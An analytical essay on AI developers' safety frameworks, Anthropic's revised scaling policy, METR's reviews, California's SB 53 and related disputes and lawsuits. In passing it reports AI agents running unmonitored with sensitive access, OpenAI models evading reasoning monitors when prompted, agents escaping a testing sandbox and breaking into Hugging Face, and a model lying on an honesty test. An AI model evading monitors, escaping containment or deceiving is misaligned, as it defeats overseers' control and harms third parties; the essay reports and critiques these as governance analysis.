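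He also argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but it had plenty of room to make them. The old policy imposed further duties once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do so, but conceded that this ability had become increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold, though Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much like the one that crossing the threshold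 would have required.

Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, but the pressure came partly from Anthropic judging its own models. An outside body with no stake in Anthropic's revenue would have felt much less of it. His argument therefore supports letting someone else decide when a model has crossed a threshold at least as strongly as it supports softening the consequences of crossing one.

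Karnofsky also offers some of the best evidence that the old policy worked. He believes that Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without the policy. Besides a research breakthrough, this required teams with other priorities to install filters, pay to run them, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and persuade partner companies to use the filters too. He is not sure the effort was worthwhile, but he had little reason to overstate the benefits of a policy he was replacing. A written standard with a public deadline seems to have changed what employees did, even though their own company wrote it.

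*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

### Was it a broken promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who wrote about OpenAI's assessors, thinks it was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that the reversal makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other.

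Another critic, Nathan Calvin, included the change in a list of decisions that made him ask what Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with his own list, which included delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but they do not settle whether it could properly withdraw this promise.

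Karnofsky replies to such critics that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and that it had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The first claim is correct. Version 1.0 let the board approve changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic said the policy would evolve over time.

The second claim fits the later versions of the policy much better than it fits the first version. In 2023 the only exception based on another developer's behaviour was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments. In a footnote on how to assign safety levels, Anthropic wrote that, to avoid a race to the bottom, the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for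 ours to". METR's original proposal for such policies suggested a broader exception for competition, but Anthropic's first version did not include it.

Version 2.2 contained a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Anthropic did not invoke this exception in February 2026. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones went ahead, "has not yet arisen", and it relied instead on its general power to amend the policy, much as Meta had when it rewrote its content rules a year earlier.

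Anthropic seems to have withdrawn the promise by a permitted route, and critics don't mainly complain that it ignored a pause the text required at the time. Cohen's reply to Hobbes implies that the promise was binding until Anthropic repealed it. But the critics are right about what Anthropic had encouraged people to expect. It had called the policy a public commitment and the pause its most notable feature. Karnofsky himself holds the company responsible for the impression that it had committed itself irrevocably.

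Repeal also took effort. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025 and needed a year, so he objects to the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. But most of the difficulty was inside the company. A few outsiders saw drafts, but the public learned of the change on the day it took effect, and nobody outside Anthropic had a right to delay it. A required notice period would have given people who relied on the promise a chance to object while the board could still change its mind.

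### Goals and reports

Anthropic replaced the pause with duties to set goals and publish information. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and public policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. It will also try not to weaken goals just because it has failed to reach them.

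Karnofsky argues that achievable goals may produce more safety than impossible ones, just as a runner goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when aiming for the world record. That is plausible, but Anthropic also decides what is achievable. In April 2026 it reported that it had met its goal of launching ambitious research projects on security, and it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Launching a project is a fairly easy target, and the later goals will be a better test. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz calls the whole arrangement a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

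The other new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, and which safeguards are in place. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover some models that only its staff can use, which matters because a company may use its most powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

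The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. They normally tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The report needs approval from both bodies only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. This requirement is a useful check on the excuse that critics fear most, but it applies only if the company admits to relying on it.

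The policy doesn't guarantee that the reports will be candid, as Karnofsky acknowledges. The August 2026 report was candid, at least in places. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that AI agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, which a company interested only in reassuring people would probably have left out. Mowshowitz discusses this and other lapses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

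### Review by outsiders

Anthropic also promised to let outsiders review Risk Reports in some circumstances. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the Trust a larger role in these reviews than it had in February.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When review is mandatory | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted | In the same case, or when the Trust asks for a review |
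| Who picks the reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board and the Trust | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| What reviewers see | The full report, except for what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights | The same, though different reviewers may see different sections |
| What they publish | Their findings, without confidential information | The same, though a review that the Trust requests may be private |

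Reviewers must have relevant expertise and reasons to be candid. They and their organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may not have close personal relationships with its staff. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the executives have already approved the report, and the reviewers cannot stop a decision they disagree with.

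A "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. The public version counts as significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust believes a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions from it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could therefore avoid mandatory review by finding that no model was highly capable. The Trust's power to request a review, which Anthropic added in April, is probably the most important improvement since February because it does not depend on how managers interpret a threshold.

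Karnofsky says outside review is required so late because it is both experimental and risky. Few organisations have the expertise and no social or financial ties to Anthropic. If a reviewer is unfair, the company can hardly discuss secret details in public to defend itself. He hoped a late deadline would still push Anthropic to practise early, and the company did arrange several reviews before they were required.

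### What METR found

METR carried out those reviews. It had helped invent policies like Anthropic's, so it presumably wants them to succeed, but it has been a demanding reviewer.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first report and a trial run, argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what was redacted from the public version.

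METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It again saw an unredacted copy, and it also used its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR expected the public text to change accordingly.

The next review was less favourable. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May. The second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, but the reviewers still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. They were criticising the argument, which could be weak even if the risk was very low.

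METR drew a similar distinction on 20 October, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

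This agreement is worrying. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage, each improvement in their abilities weakens the case for their safety. METR also concluded, from some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, which is a good argument for letting a reviewer read the rest.

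### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Whether a model counts as "highly capable" depends on its ability to do AI research. If models speed up the work of building better models, dangerous abilities might arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic soon found this threshold ambiguous and rewrote it. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave two ways to meet it. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" that AI's abilities were advancing twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI, with automation a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If AI normally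 improved ninefold in a year by some measure, it would have to improve 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

In July Anthropic made the second test stricter. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose that pace was 10 points a year on some scale of AI ability, and that without AI's help progress would since have slowed to 5. An observed pace of 12 points would have passed the numerical test in April but not in July, when 20 would have been needed.

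Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may stay steady rather than accelerate. The argument is reasonable, but it shows how much depends on the power to amend. Given the same facts, read just as honestly, Anthropic could have crossed the threshold in June but not in August.

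On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR estimated that the models' abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as giving a range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast and attributing most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

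Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. He adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning, however. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. "We redacted a lot," conceded Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy also helps Anthropic stay ahead of its competitors,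 and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would report in the coming weeks on where it stood under its policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already compared her colleagues' findings with the policy's text and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic agreed with her that it had met the threshold. It said it based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because either observed or expected acceleration is enough. METR's range leaves some doubt about whether the observed pace had doubled.

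Still, the choice of grounds could matter, because the policy requires outside review when a redacted report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that review is not yet mandatory. The policy's summary suggests otherwise, since it lists external review among the things Anthropic will do at this threshold. Anthropic may never make the argument, and the Trust could ask for a review anyway. But if the question arose, the company's own officer would answer it first.

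### A delay of six weeks

That month, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

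It is unclear how much METR or the policy contributed to the delay. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. He had been calling for a slower pace since September, while METR was still working. METR's findings may have strengthened his case inside the company. But crossing the threshold obliged Anthropic to delay only if it also had a clear lead or all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures. Anthropic itself set both the standard and the length of the delay.

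The old policy, version 2.2, might have demanded much more. It had a similar threshold for AI that dramatically accelerated AI progress, and once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have needed at least enough security to keep out thieves working for a state. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

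The two thresholds differ. The old one required effective compute to grow roughly 1,000-fold in a year, and Anthropic might not have met it in November. If it had, it might still have used the exception for careless competitors to lower the required safeguards. But it would then have had to acknowledge publicly how dangerous AI, including its own models, had become, and to press the government for regulation. Under the version in force, it could continue without invoking any exception.

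## Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, California law already required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law did not prevent the change because it lets developers choose most of what their frameworks contain and rewrite them later. Anthropic had also published a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law. New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules. Officials can now punish a developer for breaking its own promises, so it matters how much the developer promises and who decides what those promises mean.

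### Promises nobody could enforce

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

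Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

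The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30, Anthropic had 24, and Apple had 4. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored nothing and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes come to 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.)

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so gets no points, even though describing its defences could help thieves. Some points were also easy to earn. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they make no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The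 commitment was so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done anyway. All 16 published their models' capabilities, for example, but doing so also helps advertise the models.

In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised to publish safety frameworks and stick to them. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, later adopted an unusually clear limit. It would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that looks for broken promises of this kind, but the figures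 are clear. The limit was precise, yet it did not bind xAI while xAI alone decided which models it covered.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities and reduces the risks. The state does not set the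 level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the law does not require it to use any. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune.

The state wrote some of the other duties itself. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

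Large developers must review their frameworks once a year. They can make significant changes without anyone's permission, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A developer could weaken a rule on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July. It could not lawfully release the model first and change the rule afterwards. Cohen pointed out this difference between being released from a duty and breaching it in reply to Hobbes, and California can now fine developers for the breach.

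Fines under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much roughly every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A court ruling that a company had broken its safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, by worrying customers and investors. But only the attorney general can bring a case over a broken framework. The judge could interpret the framework independently, since SB 53 doesn't require courts to defer to the developer's interpretation.

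The attorney general may have trouble learning of a breach. SB 53 therefore protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks and report them, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. An employee in another department who discovers the same problem does not get that protection.

The computing threshold leaves a different sort of gap. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer if it has trained a single model above the threshold. But the framework and the public reports have to cover only frontier models, so SB 53 may not require Anthropic to include some of its best models in either. This depends partly on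 how Kaplan counted, because SB 53 includes the computing used for later fine-tuning.

The gap will widen as training methods improve. Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a year later can build an equally dangerous one with a fifth as many. The new model takes 6 × 10^25 operations and falls outside the law. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers every year on whether the definition needs updating.

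### New York and the European Union

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed the act that December, and the final law follows California's approach instead.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that does not sign must satisfy the European Commission in some other way. The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over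 a model.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must justify its criteria to the EU's AI Office |
| Who checks | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new state office to collect information | The AI Office, and usually independent evaluators too |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
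| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, and fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU's arrangement is the strictest of the three. Its computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so it would still cover the cheaper model in the example. But the developer still proposes the level of risk it will accept, and an evaluator who finds that a model is within that level has not shown that the level is sensible.

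### What did "in conjunction with" mean?

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. A model at this level could, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but assumed it might because the model had passed all three of the company's hacking tests.

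Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards its framework required. These safeguards were meant to catch a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. A table in the framework describes the risks of a High model in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. Whether OpenAI needed the safeguards it was accused of omitting depends on how the two columns relate.

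| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Words that support it | The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy | The risk column describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
| When OpenAI needs the safeguards | Whenever it uses a High model widely inside the company | Only if the model can also work alone for long periods |
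| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? | Yes | No, because OpenAI believed it lacked that ability |

A review of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had only recently noticed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

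The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. A reader checking what OpenAI must do would naturally look in the column headed "safeguard guidelines", which contains no exception. OpenAI's reading has some support, though, because the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and it would be odd to guard against something a model cannot do.

An appendix to the framework brings the two readings closer together. It lists several ways to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including using tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model cannot act alone. So even on the strict reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The readings differ mainly over the burden of proof. On the strict reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model could not work alone, while on OpenAI's reading, it needed safeguards only if the model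 could.

OpenAI conceded that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, backed by the judgement of its own experts. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been an adequate safeguard. OpenAI assumed the worst about hacking because it could not rule it out, but it was much less cautious about autonomy, where assuming the worst would have made the missing safeguards compulsory.

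OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53 and promised to clarify its intended meaning in a later version. Under *Kisor*, an American agency would get little deference for an interpretation it first announced when it needed a defense, and a judge would have no obvious reason to treat a company more generously. But no judge has considered the question, and the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

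Google had a similar argument with the Midas Project that February, as Gallagher recounts. Google's framework requires new risk tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new tests, Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old tests still applied. It later added that it had done more testing and found the system safe. A week after that, it released a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had been using this model all along.

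### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. The document also serves as a public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU code, and it covers the code's four risks. OpenAI defined Tiers 1 to 3 for three of them. For example, a model at Tier 2 for chemical and biological weapons could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Tier 3 model could help an expert make a new threat. OpenAI defined no tiers for the fourth risk, manipulation, and called its approach to it "exploratory".

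In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released three models since May (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) without assigning any of them a tier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the reports that accompanied the models. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its tests under the older Preparedness Framework.

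Whether OpenAI promised to publish tiers is less clear than the complaint suggests. The framework commits OpenAI to using tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and to reviewing them before accepting a risk. OpenAI also promised to document the "results" of its assessments in the reports that SB 53 requires, and to publish "details" when it launches a model. A tier is surely a result, so the Midas Project's reading is natural. But OpenAI might answer that it assigned the tiers privately and published enough details, or that assigning them was not practicable. If a court found a breach, it would have to decide how many there were. Counting the three releases would allow a maximum fine of $3 million, while counting the nine missing tiers would allow $9 million.

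For some risks the omission hardly matters, because anybody can work out the missing tier. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity under its older Preparedness Framework, which defines Critical almost word for word as the new framework defines Tier 3. Loss of control is different, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. Under the new framework, a Tier 2 model for this risk can, among other things, reliably evade monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra models could evade its monitors when testers told them to, although they were less likely than an earlier model to break safety restrictions overall. A reader would want OpenAI to decide whether that amounts to Tier 2, but OpenAI gave no public answer under the new framework.

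### Do developers promise less when promises bind?

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It described the older one as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The campaign Not For Private Gain calls the newer one "watered-down".

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |
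| At the highest level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Do not deploy the model unless safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new agents, and models in development that reach the Critical level | Covers some, for the risk that they circumvent oversight |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
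| Changes | OpenAI's leadership decides, after advice from an internal safety group | OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process, and it publishes significant changes with reasons within 30 days |

The campaigners are right about the most important row, because a promise to stop developing a model is much more demanding than a promise not to deploy it. They exaggerate the difference on other points. The older commitment to outside testing also applied only when OpenAI thought it was warranted, and the newer document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk.

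Astra showed the effect of having two documents. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it judged that Astra was Critical. OpenAI slowed its training, announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, and restarted its largest training run ten days later. OpenAI could argue that the announcement specified the necessary safeguards, while Not For Private Gain regards the response as improvised. Either way, California would struggle to fine OpenAI for breaking this rule, because the rule is not in the document that OpenAI chose as its legal framework.

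Anthropic made a similar choice earlier, just before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no safeguards that Anthropic must apply when a model reaches one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to SB 53 by separating what they promise from what the state can enforce. This is good evidence that legal liability makes companies careful about which promises they expose to it, but weaker evidence that it makes them promise less overall. OpenAI kept its older framework. Anthropic did drop the pause from its voluntary policy, but SB 53's fines were a smaller concern there, and its reasons had more to do with competitors. A separate legal document could also have an innocent explanation, since a company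 that has to satisfy both California and the EU might reasonably want one text that uses their definitions and another that its researchers can revise as they learn.

OpenAI's new framework also suggests that a legislature can respond to thin promises by naming the subjects a developer must address. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the policy's definition of severe harm. A year later the company brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, presumably because the EU code names it. OpenAI had to address the subject but still chose to say very little about it. The FCC's three-hour guideline had much the same result.

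### A lawsuit over duties OpenAI did not write

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's poorly secured testing created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law.

A public nuisance is, roughly, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as the right to safety. OpenAI did not write that rule and cannot amend it, and a court decides what counts as unreasonable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. Bonta counts the attack as one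 of 80 known incidents.

OpenAI's own framework would have been a poor basis for this complaint. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and the models in the incident were still being tested. Its security measures do include running models in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with connections to the outside restricted "by default". But OpenAI had a sandbox, so it could argue that it kept this promise even though the sandbox failed. Under nuisance law, the state can ask whether the precautions were good enough.

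The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but the state alleges that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out. Explaining what it privately meant would not help OpenAI much against this claim, because the issue is whether its words misled other people.

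News reports of the suit mention no separate claim under SB 53. The suit could still rely on SB 53, since a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law. But under SB 53 itself, the state can seek only fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, either order could cost far more than $1 million.

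OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since OpenAI's models were not the only ones to break into other companies' systems. A court might ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and the rest of the industry does not set a high standard. But the reply does not address the allegation that OpenAI had warnings about its own agents and carried on. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, some of them presumably covered by the subpoena the office served in September.

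Giving an elected official such a broad standard is risky, as the FCC's treatment of ABC showed. Bonta has less power to abuse it, because he must persuade a judge before OpenAI has to change anything, whereas ABC had to sue to stop the FCC. But going through a court is slow. Bonta filed four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, during which OpenAI will train many more models.

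### Outside auditors

An auditor could check a developer's compliance before something went wrong. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could probably find out in an afternoon whether it had assigned the missing risk tiers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is trying to build the expertise for such audits. Gallagher supports the audits but thinks they would achieve little alone. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it complied, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

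She prefers the model of financial accounting. American companies hire their own auditors, but an independent board writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something comparable for AI. The government would choose the results it wanted, and private bodies licensed by the government would compete to devise ways of achieving them.

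The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that officials could write good standards now, because AI is changing too fast. He argues that leaving the technical details to people who understand them may be a strength of SB 53. This is a serious objection to fixing particular tests in a statute, because the tests could be out of date within months, as the computing threshold already seems to be. The objection is weaker against naming the risks a framework must cover, or requiring someone other than the developer to check it.

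AI developers favour more outside scrutiny than SB 53 requires, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) called independent assessments critical, but it was describing assessments by experts whom OpenAI invites. On the day Forlini's report appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for federal regulation. That November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training.

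A bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was milder. The Next Web reported in October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that evaluators would not have needed a licence and that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this part was badly worded and would be rewritten. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

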